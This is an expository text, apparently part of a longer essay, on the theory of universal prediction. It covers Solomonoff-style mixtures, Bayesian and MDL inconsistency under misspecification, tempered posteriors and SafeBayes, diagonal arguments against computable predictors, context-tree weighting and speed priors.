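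Dominance also gives a rate. A predictor that follows the rule f where it applies and copies R elsewhere has no loss on the selected bits, so R's total log loss on them is at most K(f) + C bits. Lattimore and colleagues had asked for a rate of this kind for normalised M, measured by the total probability given to the wrong bits. For R, that total is at most (K(f) + C) ln 2, because 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, where p is the probability R gives to the correct bit.

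The rule may also give probabilities. Suppose a program can calculate the chance of each label from the image and the earlier data. Kusum shows that R's forecasts for the labels then converge to these chances with probability 1, whatever the source of the images.

Many useful rules have exceptions that follow no probability law. If an opponent breaks the repetition on 1 per cent of the even bits, the sequence does not satisfy the exact rule, so the interval theorem does not apply, but the comparison of losses still does. A predictor that gives each repetition a probability of 0.99 and copies R's predictions on the odd bits has an average loss of 0.081 bits per even bit. R's average loss on the even bits exceeds this by at most an amount that tends to zero.

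### Calibration on every sequence

A predictor is *calibrated* if events that it gives a probability near p occur in a proportion near p of cases. The mixture of the 0.4 and 0.7 coins was not calibrated, because it kept forecasting 0.4 for heads while half the tosses came up heads. Kusum proves that R is calibrated, in a slightly weaker sense, on every sequence.

We can choose a range of forecasts, such as 0.65 to 0.75, and give each step a weight that depends on R's forecast. The weight is zero when the forecast is outside the range and rises gradually to 1 inside it. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted frequency of 1s and the weighted average forecast tends to zero.

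The reason is that a persistent error would let another predictor gain an unlimited number of bits on R. Suppose that R keeps forecasting 0.7 while 80 per cent of the bits are 1s. A predictor that multiplies R's probability for a 1 by 1.15 and its probability for a 0 by 0.65 forecasts 0.805 and 0.195. It gains about 0.037 bits on R per step, or 370 bits in 10,000 steps. But this predictor uses only R's forecasts and a short rule, so it is in R's class, and dominance limits its total gain to a fixed number of bits.

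The gradual weights are necessary. Someone who could read R's forecasts exactly could build a sequence by always choosing the less likely bit. No 1s would then occur at the steps where R's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2. However, R's forecasts approach 1/2 on this sequence, as M's do on the one built against M, and fast enough for their distances from 1/2 to have a finite sum. If the weight rises gradually from zero at 1/2, the total weight is also finite, and the theorem places no constraint on the forecasts at these steps. A sharp cut-off at 1/2 would reveal the mismatch, but no program can reliably decide from approximations which side of the cut-off a forecast is on.

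### What the fourth answer leaves out

No computable oracle is reflective. If one were, R would be a computable measure that dominates every computable measure, which Putnam's argument rules out. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values but cannot detect when they have settled. M's forecasts are also limit computable, so R is not clearly harder to compute than M. However, many oracles satisfy the rules, and the constant C depends on which one the predictor uses. The predictor therefore requires an arbitrary choice of oracle as well as of universal machine.

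The interval theorem covers fewer models than Kosoy's. Suppose a process tosses a coin twice, replaces it with another of unknown bias, tosses that one twice, and so on. Whatever the biases are, heads followed by tails is as likely as tails followed by heads within each pair. This equality defines an incomplete model to which Kosoy's forecaster converges. The interval theorem does not cover this model, because the equality places no limits on the probability that the next toss is heads and cannot be expressed as bounds on the probability of a single event about the next two tosses. The theorem's guarantee can also be weak for models it does cover. For the noisy-sensor model, it guarantees only that the forecasts converge to the range between 0.1 and 0.9, and a predictor that always forecasts 1/2 also meets that condition.

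For rules that give probabilities, the guarantee permits exceptions on a set of sequences with probability zero. M is already known to have such exceptions. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extends the examples that Hutter, Muchnik and Lattimore found for the fair coin to every computable measure whose forecasts all lie between ε and 1 − ε for some positive ε. For each such measure, Saarinen constructs a universal semimeasure and a Martin-Löf random sequence on which the semimeasure's forecasts fail to converge to the true probabilities. Saarinen also proves that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence if we require convergence for both possible next bits. That sequence continues with 0 whenever the mixture gives the extended string no more probability than the true measure does. At every 0 in the sequence, the mixture's forecasts for the two possible bits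 sum to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount. The same loss of probability spoils M's forecasts of repeated bits. R loses no probability, so this particular argument does not apply to it.

Saarinen calls these sequences adversarial because their construction uses the predictor itself, and suggests that M may still work well in tasks where nobody is trying to fool the learner. Lattimore and colleagues' sequence is also adversarial in this sense. Such sequences are a greater concern for the fourth answer than for the first, because the fourth is meant to let the unexplained part of the data come from any source, including an opponent.

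The result for probabilistic rules depends on the oracle. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether normalised M also learns such rules, and Kusum states that the reflective result does not settle this. Lattimore and colleagues' proof for exact rules does not carry over directly, because it cuts off each program's output at the first label that contradicts the rule. No single label can contradict a rule that gives a label a 90 per cent chance of being correct.

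## Whether low log loss brings good hypotheses and few errors

On any data, the total log loss of a mixture over a countable class is at most log(1/w) bits more than that of a member with prior weight w. This bound does not directly guarantee a good hypothesis or few wrong guesses. When the true process is outside the class, nearly all the posterior weight can stay on hypotheses that predict new data worse than the best member does, however much data the learner has seen.

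The two facts are compatible because the bound applies to the mixture's own forecasts, which can be better than those of its members. On tosses of a fair coin, the coins of bias 1/4 and 3/4 each lose 1.21 bits per toss on average, but an equal average of their forecasts loses only 1 bit. A mixture of these two coins cannot keep that advantage, because it never gives the data more probability than the better-fitting coin. In an infinite class, there can always be another member that happens to fit the data so far. The mixture can then have a lower log loss than the best member while its weight keeps shifting between members.

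### Turning classifiers into probability models

Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a case of this in classification, where a learner predicts a label, 0 or 1, from an input. A *classifier* is a rule that assigns a label to every input, and its error rate is the fraction of new examples it labels incorrectly. Their 2007 paper of the same title gave a fuller proof and lowered one of the figures. Both papers cover Bayesian inference and the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, under which a learner chooses the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data.

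Bayes' rule needs probabilities, and a classifier supplies only labels. Grünwald and Langford therefore give each classifier an unknown error rate θ. The resulting model assigns probability 1 − θ to the label that the classifier predicts and θ to the other, whatever the input. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction e of m examples, the best-fitting θ is e, and the log loss on the labels is mH(e) bits, where

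H(e) = e log(1/e) + (1 − e) log(1/(1 − e)).

H rises with e up to e = 1/2, so among classifiers that beat guessing, a lower error rate means a lower log loss. The model nearest to the truth in KL divergence therefore comes from the classifier with the lowest error rate. However, the conversion assumes that a classifier is equally reliable on all inputs.

### Easy and hard examples

The class contains one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones. Each returns its own binary feature of the input as the label. Suppose the good classifier errs on 20 per cent of examples and every bad one errs on 30 per cent. In the construction for MDL, 60 per cent of the examples are hard and the rest are easy. Every bad classifier is correct on the easy examples, and on each hard example it has a one-half chance of being wrong, independently of the other bad classifiers. The good classifier is wrong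 20 per cent of the time on both kinds.

After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, the probability that a given bad classifier has guessed every hard label correctly is 2^(−600). But the list of classifiers is infinite, and if we take a few times 2^600 classifiers from the start of it, at least one has almost certainly made no errors on the 1,000 examples.

MDL adds the bits needed to identify a classifier, log(1/P(c)) for a prior P, to the bits needed to specify which labels it gets wrong. The prior has to fall slowly along the list. For example, it can divide the bad classifiers into groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give the a-th group a share of the weight proportional to 1/(a(a + 1)). Identifying the lucky classifier then takes about 620 bits, and it has no errors to describe. The good classifier's 200 errors take about 717 bits, so MDL selects the lucky one by a margin of nearly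 100 bits.

On new examples, the lucky classifier is wrong 30 per cent of the time, like all the other bad ones, so it soon loses its lead to another lucky classifier further down the list. The number of bits needed to identify a lucky classifier grows by about 0.6 per example, while the good classifier's loss grows by H(0.2), or 0.722 bits, so the good classifier never catches up. Grünwald and Langford prove that the good classifier's posterior weight falls exponentially relative to the lucky ones, however close to 1 its prior weight is.

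The Bayesian mixture has a low log loss throughout, at most about 630 bits on the 1,000 labels, compared with 722 for the good classifier. It is nearly certain of the label on easy examples, where the bad classifiers agree, and its forecast stays close to 1/2 on hard ones, where they disagree. No single classifier in the mixture can vary its confidence this way, because each has one error rate for all inputs.

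### The size of the gap

Grünwald and Langford prove that when the best classifier has error rate μ, both MDL and a Bayesian who uses only the most probable classifier can settle on classifiers with any error rate below H(μ)/2. The gap between the two error rates is largest at μ = 0.2, where the chosen classifiers' error rate can be almost 0.361. The ratio between them is larger when μ is small. If the best error rate is 0.01, the learner's can be about 0.04.

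The construction is different for a Bayesian who averages over the whole posterior. For μ = 0.2, 40 per cent of the examples are hard, and every classifier guesses on them. On easy examples the good classifier is always right, while the bad ones are wrong a little under 10 per cent of the time. Averaging cannot remove these errors, because the bad classifiers all make them on the same examples. The average has an error rate of up to 0.2586. The 2004 paper sketched an argument that the limit here is also H(μ)/2. The 2007 paper proves only the smaller figure, although Grünwald and Langford strongly suspect that the larger one is correct.

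Low log loss puts some limit on the errors. Whenever the averaging learner predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the log loss. The number of errors therefore cannot exceed the log loss in bits, so the long-run average error rate is at most H(μ). At μ = 0.01 this is a useful limit of about 8 per cent, but at μ = 0.2 it is about 72 per cent, which is above the 50 per cent error rate of random guessing.

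Another rule finds the best classifier with the same data and prior. It minimizes the *Occam's razor bound*,

(observed error rate) + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m)/(2m)).

If the good classifier in the example above has a prior weight of 1/2, it scores about 0.26. The lucky classifier scores about 0.47 because its low prior weight makes the second term large. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule's error rate approaches the lowest in the class for every source of independent examples.

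They agree that their learning problem is unlikely to arise in practice. The result also depends on the prior. If the prior weight of the k-th classifier falls like 1/k² instead of roughly 1/k, the limit for MDL drops to H(μ)/4, and the argument works only for small μ. They described the problem to three Bayesians, who all said they would convert the classifiers into probabilities in the same way.

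### The same failure in linear regression

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for a more natural example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Their learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 variables. The true relation is

Y = 0.1 (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise.

The learner averages over linear models that use the first p variables, for every p from 0 to 50. It assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere. In reality, each data point has a 50% chance of having all its variables and Y equal to zero, and is otherwise an ordinary noisy one. The class still contains the true regression function, and the member nearest to the truth uses exactly the right four variables.

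On average over 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with far too many variables. Up to about 100 data points, the average squared error was roughly three times that of the best member. The learner eventually recovered, but took longer when it could use 100 variables instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take these results as strong evidence, though not proof, that it would never recover with no limit on the number of variables. The same learner did very well with either 50 or 100 variables when the noise had constant variance and no points were fixed at zero.

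Meanwhile, the learner's log loss was very low. In one run, after about 90 points, its total log loss was more than 43 bits below that of the best member. If the data had come from the learner's own model and prior, the chance of such a lead over the true member would have been less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead *hypercompression*. Half the data are at zero, and the complex models predict those points very precisely. This lowers the log loss by more than the badly wrong regression function raises it elsewhere.

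For any single linear model with a given noise variance, a lower expected log loss means a lower squared error. This does not hold for a mixture, which can be unlike any of its members. The problem can arise when the members' forecast distributions do not form a convex set. The set of linear models with normal noise is not convex, since an average of two normal distributions is usually not normal.

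### Whether a universal class is exposed

Solomonoff's class contains its own mixture M, so M can never have a lower log loss than every member. Neither paper analyses this class, and the rest of this discussion is inference from the definitions.

Solomonoff's class is useful here because, besides the mixture, it contains predictors that average other predictors' forecasts afresh at each step, and predictors that use more sophisticated methods. Containing the mixture alone would not be enough. If we add the Bayesian mixture of the 1/4 and 3/4 coins to the class as a third member, the mixture's forecasts still drift towards one coin or the other, and no member of the class forecasts 1/2 throughout.

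In the first classification problem, for instance, a short program can follow the first 30 bad classifiers when they agree and the good classifier otherwise. This program is wrong on about 12 per cent of examples, fewer than the best classifier in the original class, and loses about 0.433 bits per example. Identifying a lucky classifier takes 0.6 bits per example. Even if the program is 1,000 bits longer than the instruction to use a given classifier, its total code length is shorter than that of the lucky classifiers after about 6,000 examples.

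Making a smaller class convex can increase the number of errors. Grünwald and Langford show this with three classifiers. On each example, one of them, chosen at random, is right, and the other two both return the result of the same coin toss. Each classifier is wrong a third of the time. An equal average of the three lowers the log loss from 0.918 to 0.792 bits per example, but its preferred label is wrong half the time, because whenever the coin toss is wrong, the two classifiers that share it outvote the one that is right. A universal class contains a rule that is never wrong, which is to follow the minority whenever the classifiers disagree.

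Even when a universal class contains the true process, its posterior can give more weight to poor hypotheses than to the true one for a very long time. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses. Many programs that print a fixed string and then only zeros match the data so far, and each assigns probability 1 to its next symbol. Because the total prior weight of such programs falls slowly with length, their combined posterior weight relative to the fair coin falls only like 1/log n. On a machine where the coin takes 10 more bits to describe than the general instruction to print a given string, these programs have about 35 times the coin's weight after a million tosses.

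M's forecasts still converge to 1/2, because the printing programs disagree about the next toss. Choosing the most probable hypothesis also works here, because after about 40 tosses the coin hypothesis has more posterior weight than any single printing program. But a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior would probably be useless for prediction.

### Lowering the learning rate

The usual repair is to make the posterior respond less strongly to the data. Raising each likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*, gives the *tempered posterior*

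w(ν) ν(x)^η / Σ w(ν′) ν′(x)^η,

where the sum runs over all members ν′. With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 it stays equal to the prior.

On tosses of a fair coin, tempering multiplies the standard deviation of the log odds between the 1/4 and 3/4 coins by η:

| Tosses n | η = 1 | η = 0.1 | η = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 bits | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 10,000 | 158 bits | 16 bits | 1.6 bits |
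| 1,000,000 | 1,585 bits | 158 bits | 1.6 bits |

A rate of 1/√n prevents the false certainty, which a fixed rate only delays. At one standard deviation, the odds in the last column are 3 to 1, which gives a forecast of 0.625 or 0.375. Either forecast loses 0.047 bits per toss more than the true probabilities would, compared with 0.21 bits more when one coin has all the weight.

Tempering slows learning when the truth is in the class. If the real coin has a bias of 3/4, the ordinary posterior needs about 13 tosses to reach expected log odds of 10 bits in favour of that bias, while a rate of 0.1 needs about 126. The regret bound still holds in a weaker form. For a fixed η between 0 and 1, the log loss from forecasting with the tempered weights exceeds that of ν by at most log(1/w(ν))/η bits.

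Tempering also helps in the first classification problem. At η = 1/2, the good classifier's 722 bits of loss count as 361, while the lucky classifiers' low prior weight still counts in full. Other bad classifiers, which make some errors but have more prior weight, then score better than the lucky ones, but the good classifier still leads them by more than 50 bits.

### How SafeBayes chooses the rate

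The right learning rate depends on the unknown source, so *SafeBayes*, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, chooses it from the data. For each candidate rate, SafeBayes goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the points before the current one, and averages the members' log losses on the current point using the posterior weights. It then picks the rate with the smallest sum of these averages. The main regression experiments try 25 rates from 1 down to 1/256.

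SafeBayes adds up the average of the members' log losses, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would add up the log loss of their average forecast. The difference is the *mixability gap*, which is 0.21 bits for evenly weighted coins of bias 1/4 and 3/4. The gap is zero when all the members with weight agree, and it grows when the mixture lowers its loss by averaging forecasts that disagree. Including the gap in the total keeps SafeBayes from rewarding hypercompression. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the ordinary Bayesian way of choosing the learning rate gave values that were too high and didn't solve the problem.

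In the regression experiment, SafeBayes selected learning rates near 0.4 in most runs of 100 points. It needed about twice as much data as in the experiment with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. In the model-averaging experiments with a correct model, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

But SafeBayes doesn't solve the problem of the two coins. It looks for a learning rate at which the posterior finds good individual members, and when the real coin is fair, neither member is better than the other. Both lose 1.21 bits on average, so the expected total loss is the same at every learning rate, and chance determines which rate SafeBayes selects.

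Grünwald's 2012 theorem covers independent data. It assumes that no two members' probabilities for an outcome differ by more than a fixed factor, and that the prior puts enough weight near the best member. Suppose we average the tempered posteriors for all sample sizes up to n, using the learning rate SafeBayes chooses. The average's weight on members that are worse than the best by any fixed amount then tends to zero as n grows. Grünwald and van Ommen call the averaging awkward and suspect that only the proof requires it. Their regression models violate the fixed-factor condition, so the support for SafeBayes on those models is experimental. Solomonoff's class also violates the condition, since one program can give a symbol probability 1 and another can give it 0.

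### Objections to tempering

To compare 25 learning rates on 1,000 data points, SafeBayes must compute 25,000 posteriors. This is manageable for linear models with standard priors, whose posteriors have exact formulas, but not for models whose posterior takes hours to approximate. For squared error, a simpler alternative is ordinary cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting. Grünwald and van Ommen report that it chose a good learning rate when they scored the predictions by squared error but failed badly when they used log loss.

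A committed Bayesian may object that a tempered posterior no longer expresses anyone's beliefs. Grünwald and van Ommen answer that a statistician who knows the model is wrong does not believe the original prior either. Another reply is that tempering can approximate ordinary conditioning on a weaker statement about the data. The *coarsened posterior* conditions on the data being close to the observed values instead of exactly equal to them. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) notes that, with a suitable prior on the size of the discrepancy, the coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior in large samples, with a power that depends on the sample size.

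The choice of rate is a more serious difficulty, because different purposes require different rates. If a model assumes a variance of 1 when the real standard deviation is σ, a rate of 1/σ² gives its intervals the correct width. That rate is 1/9 when σ is 3 and 4 when σ is 1/2, so no single rate suits a model with one parameter of each kind. More generally, according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, one learning rate cannot usually correct the uncertainty of all parameters. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) reports that even for a single model, calibrating intervals to different coverage levels can give different posteriors. It proposes another criterion for the rate, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) observes that the existing methods reflect different goals.

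A recent proposal is to choose the learning rate with a posterior predictive check, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, in the standard linear model with normal noise, this check cannot distinguish between learning rates at any sample size. It also cites a result that tempering does not affect predictions in large samples. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* finds that if the ordinary and tempered posteriors both settle, they settle on the same hypotheses. A fixed rate below 1 can therefore change which hypotheses end up with the weight only if the ordinary posterior fails to settle, as in Grünwald and Langford's example.

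It remains uncertain how often real data require a learning rate well below 1. Grünwald and van Ommen say they do not know, and they add that someone who looked at their regression data would probably have chosen a better model. They recommend ordinary Bayesian updating to anyone who only wants a low log loss.

### Weighting by the loss that matters

A learner evaluated by a loss other than log loss can use that loss directly in its weights. If L(ν) is the total loss of hypothesis ν so far, the learner gives ν a weight proportional to w(ν)e^(−ηL(ν)). When L is log loss in natural units, this is the tempered posterior. The hypotheses no longer have to be probability models, so the learner can use classifiers without converting them.

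Vladimir Vovk identified the losses for which this works as well as Bayesian updating does for log loss. A loss is *mixable* at rate η if, for any weights v(ν) that sum to 1 and any predictions by the hypotheses, the learner can make a single prediction whose loss is at most

−(1/η) ln Σ v(ν) e^(−η · loss of ν)

whichever outcome occurs. When we add up these limits over time, the weights cancel as they do in Bayesian updating, and the learner's total loss is at most L(ν) + ln(1/w(ν))/η for every ν. Log loss is mixable at η = 1. Squared error is mixable at η = 2 when outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, so its regret is at most half of ln(1/w), however long the sequence. The prediction that achieves this is not always the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

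The number of wrong guesses is not mixable. A learner that always makes a definite guess can be wrong every time, while one of the two constant guesses, always 0 or always 1, is right at least half the time. It does better to pick a hypothesis at random according to the weights and follow its guess. For any loss between 0 and 1, the mixability gap is then at most η/8 per step, so after n steps

expected total loss ≤ L(ν) + ln(1/w(ν))/η + ηn/8.

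A small η makes the second term large, and a large η does the same to the third. The best compromise for a hypothesis of weight w is η = √(8 ln(1/w)/n), which gives a regret of at most √(n ln(1/w)/2). With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the bounds compare as follows:

| Steps | Log loss (bits) | Squared error | Any loss between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 6.9 | 263 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 6.9 | 2,628 |
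| 100,000,000 | 20 | 6.9 | 26,283 |

No learner can guarantee that it will make fewer than order √n more errors than the better of the two constant guesses. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every learner makes n/2 errors on average. Whichever constant guess turns out better makes about 0.4√n fewer on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

This learner does well on the classification problem where MDL fails. The good classifier makes 200 errors in 1,000 examples. If its prior weight is 1/2, the learner makes at most about 219 errors in expectation on the same examples. The classifiers MDL chooses would make about 300 errors on 1,000 new examples. The learner's bound holds for any sequence of examples, whether or not they are independent, provided that the sequence does not depend on the learner's random choices.

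Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as an attempt to find a higher learning rate than this worst-case one when the data allow faster learning. The worst-case method needs no such search, but its weights suit only the loss used to compute them. A learner using it needs a separate set of weights for each loss and has to know in advance which losses will matter, whereas an ordinary Bayesian can use one posterior for every decision.

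## Whether a computable predictor can keep the guarantees

No program can calculate M's forecasts, so a real machine has to run some other predictor. No computable predictor, however well it approximates M, keeps M's main property, convergence to the true probabilities for every computable source. This follows from Putnam's diagonal argument, which was used earlier to show that no program can list the computable measures. The argument gives an algorithm that takes any computable predictor and prints a sequence on which its forecasts never converge to the true probabilities.

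### An algorithm that defeats any computable predictor

Let ρ be a program that reads a string of bits and returns the probability that the next bit is 1. The following loop prints a sequence:

1. Run ρ on the bits printed so far.
2. Print the bit to which ρ gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal.
3. Return to step 1.

The predictor ρ loses at least one bit per step, as M does on the sequence built against it. Unlike that construction, this one is a program only slightly longer than ρ, so the sequence is computable. A predictor that runs this program gives every bit probability 1 and loses nothing. If ρ's output is accurate only to within 0.01, each printed bit has probability at most 0.51, and ρ still loses at least 0.97 bits per step.

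Against Laplace's rule, the loop prints 010101… forever. The rule starts by giving each bit probability 1/2, so the loop prints 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the loop prints 1, which makes the counts equal again. Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits on the first 1,000 symbols of this simple sequence. A predictor that keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1 soon learns the alternation, but the loop prints a different sequence when run against that predictor.

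A computable predictor ρ may average over an enormous class, but it cannot dominate the source that prints ρ's diagonal sequence, so every computable approximation to M is misspecified for some computable process. Extra computing time doesn't remove the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the predictor that confidently forecasts the opposite of ρ takes about as long to run as ρ does. Adding this predictor to the mixture protects against it, but the same construction then gives an opposite predictor for the enlarged mixture.

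Letting the approximation run longer at each step doesn't help either. Sterkenburg observes that anyone using an approximation has to decide when to stop improving a forecast and issue it. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and the loop applies to it. Otherwise, the procedure is no more usable than M.

Sterkenburg also gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below, a fact that came up in the discussion of the hybrid predictors. If such a program existed, we could run it on longer and longer runs of 1s until it showed that M's forecast for another 1 is above 1/2, which must happen because M learns the sequence of all 1s. We could then add a 0, extend the sequence with 1s until the program again showed a forecast above 1/2, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give each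 added 0 a probability below 1/2. M would therefore fail to converge on a computable sequence, which is impossible.

It is less clear how much the diagonal sequence matters in practice. The loop contains a copy of ρ, so for a one-megabyte predictor, M's regret bound guarantees an advantage only after about 8 million symbols. Few natural processes would contain a copy of the predictor, but an opponent who has its code can run the loop.

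### What each kind of prior can dominate

The loop works against computable predictors, and one can ask how far computability has to give way before a universal predictor exists. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, reduced 49 versions of this question to four basic results, which Hutter proved in full two years later. The main cases are these:

| Predictor | Can it dominate all computable measures? | All lower semicomputable semimeasures? | All limit-computable measures? |
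|---|---|---|---|
| Computable measure or semimeasure | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes (M) | Yes (M) | No |
| Limit-computable measure | Yes (rescaled M) | Yes (rescaled M) | No |

The table has no row for lower semicomputable measures because they are all computable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so raising the lower bounds on all but one of them lowers the upper bound on the remaining one. A universal predictor that a program can approximate from below must therefore assign probabilities that add up to less than 1 for some lengths.

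Hutter's proof of the first row also covers the prediction of a single whole number. Take any computable distribution P and divide the numbers into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Pick the number in the n-th group to which P gives the least probability, and let Q give it probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The twentieth group has 524,288 members, so P gives the chosen number at most 1/524,288, while Q gives it 1/420, over 1,200 times as much. The ratio of Q's probability to P's grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate Q, even though Q is computable.

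For the last column, Hutter uses the fact that a function is limit computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can calculate it to any precision. With that oracle, the loop defeats limit-computable predictors in the same way. Sterkenburg notes that such arguments rule out a solution at every higher level of computability. He also asks why someone who has given up computability should prefer M to a plain mixture of all computable measures, which is a true measure and rests on a more natural assumption about the source.

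### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth, whom Ebtekar and colleagues list among the critics of universal induction as a gold standard, argues that two common defenses of it conflict. When critics object that M depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders reply that the choice stops mattering, because on data from any computable source the mixtures for two machines both converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. When critics object that M is uncomputable, defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that the second reply undermines the first, because two computable approximations need not converge to each other.

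Two predictors can fail to reach agreement even when they see the same data. For example, one might be Laplace's rule and the other an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that 0 and 1 alternate forever. If the data do alternate, then after 1,000 symbols the first predictor gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it a probability close to 1. More data only widen their disagreement about the future as a whole. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that, in general, if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards complete disagreement.

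A defender can answer that the approximation is only a tool for calculation, and that the learner's real prior is still M. Neth replies that it is hard to see how a physical agent could have an uncomputable prior when everything it can represent or act on is computable. The defender would also have to show that the approximation matches M's forecasts closely where it matters. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor with a small average gap from the universal mixture can still make very large errors on a particular source. This result is relevant to neural networks trained to imitate M.

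One could instead accept only approximations that agree about which events are possible. These would merge, but they would all have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. That assumes more about the world than computability, which universal induction was meant to avoid. The dilemma is not a problem for subjective Bayesians, who make such assumptions openly and do not need a universal prior.

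Ebtekar and colleagues' regret theorem offers a way to avoid the first half of the dilemma. It justifies the choice of machine by the information available to the learner rather than by convergence between machines. It does not solve the problem of computability, because their optimal predictor is also uncomputable.

A more modest reply gives up universality but seems to me the most useful in practice. Two computable mixtures converge to each other on data from any source that both dominate, so they can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them is misspecified. The important properties of an approximation are then which sources it covers, how quickly it learns them and how long it takes to run.

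### Context-tree weighting

Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published context-tree weighting in 1995. Its hypotheses are Markov models in which the next bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits. For example, the probability of a 1 may take one value after a 1, another after 00 and a third after 10. This model is a tree with three leaves, one for each context. The method averages over all trees that look back at most D bits, and over all probabilities at their leaves.

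For each context s, the program counts the a zeros and b ones that have followed it, and forecasts a 1 with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying these forecasts gives a probability E(s) for all the bits that followed s. The program then combines the contexts:

W(s) = ½ E(s) + ½ W(0s) W(1s),

with W(s) = E(s) when s already has D bits. The two halves correspond to stopping at s and looking one bit further back. At the empty context, W is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

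There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5 and about 210 billion of depth at most 6. But when the maximum depth is D, a new bit changes the counts of only D + 1 contexts, so the program needs only D + 1 small calculations to update the exact average over all the trees.

A tree's prior weight is 1/2 for each decision to stop or to look further. With D = 10, the three-leaf example takes five decisions and costs 5 bits. Each leaf then costs at most ½ log m + 1 bits for m visits, and the total is largest when the visits are evenly spread. The regret against the best such tree, with the best probabilities at its leaves, is therefore at most

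5 + 3 (½ log(n/3) + 1) bits.

This comes to 20.6 bits for a thousand symbols and 35.5 for a million. A method that always used the last ten bits would have 1,024 contexts to learn, and the same calculation bounds its regret at about 6,100 bits over a million symbols.

The bound holds on every sequence, but it compares the method only with trees of limited depth. Shalizi's even process, whose completed runs of 1s always have even length, lies outside this class. The best model that looks back nine bits loses about 0.013 bits per symbol more than the true process, or 13,000 bits over a million symbols. A tree with ten leaves achieves this loss, and the regret bound against that tree is only about 110 bits. Almost all the excess loss therefore comes from the limit on depth, and more data cannot reduce the loss per symbol that this limit causes.

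### Two-part MDL

Two-part MDL can use a much broader class but predicts with one hypothesis at a time. For a class of programs, it minimizes the description length K(ν) − log ν(x). This minimum is uncomputable over all programs but computable over a finite list of programs that always halt.

If every hypothesis is deterministic and one of them, μ, is true, MDL makes fewer than 1/w(μ) errors, or 2^(K(μ)) with Solomonoff's weights. This is because each error refutes the selected hypothesis, which had at least as much prior weight as μ, and the weights sum to at most 1. Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter proved a bound of the same order on the total squared error for countable classes of probabilistic hypotheses, and showed that it cannot be improved in general.

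To see how MDL can make so many errors, suppose the data are all zeros and there are 1,024 hypotheses with almost equal weights. One predicts zeros forever. The others predict zeros until their first 1, which comes at a different step for each, between 1 and 1,023. If the weights slightly favour the hypotheses that fail sooner, then at each step MDL selects the one that is about to fail, and it makes 1,023 errors in a row. The mixture gives only a small probability to each wrong 1 until few hypotheses are left. Its total squared error is about 1.3, compared with 2,046 for MDL.

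For a source with a 100-bit program, the full mixture's total squared error is at most about 69, while the bound for MDL is around 10³⁰. The worst case needs a long series of equally short hypotheses that fail one after another, which an ordinary statistical model is unlikely to contain. Hutter later proved that when the true process belongs to a countable class, MDL's forecasts of the entire future also converge to the true probabilities without further assumptions, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

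MDL also lacks the mixture's guarantee when the true process is outside the class. In the earlier example, the coins have biases 1/4 and 3/4, and the tosses alternate between tails and heads, starting with tails. If ties go to the 3/4 coin, MDL selects that coin just before each tail and the 1/4 coin just before each head, so it loses 2 bits on every toss. Over 1,000 tosses it loses 2,000 bits, while either coin alone loses about 1,208 and the mixture loses at most one bit more than that.

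### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 keeps programs of every length but penalizes slow ones. It is calculated in phases. In phase i, a program of ℓ bits may run for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so all the programs together take at most about 2^i steps. The prior S(x) is the sum of 2^(−i) · 2^(−ℓ) over every phase i and every program whose output begins with x within that phase's time limit.

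A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print x contributes at least 2^(−2ℓ)/t. If some program prints the first n bits of a sequence in t(n) steps, the log loss of S on them is therefore at most

2ℓ + log t(n) bits.

For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, this bound is about 240 bits after a million symbols, compared with 100 bits for M. The guarantee weakens gradually for slower programs. If t(n) is 2^(n/10), the loss is still at most n/10 + 2ℓ bits, but once t(n) reaches 2ⁿ, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

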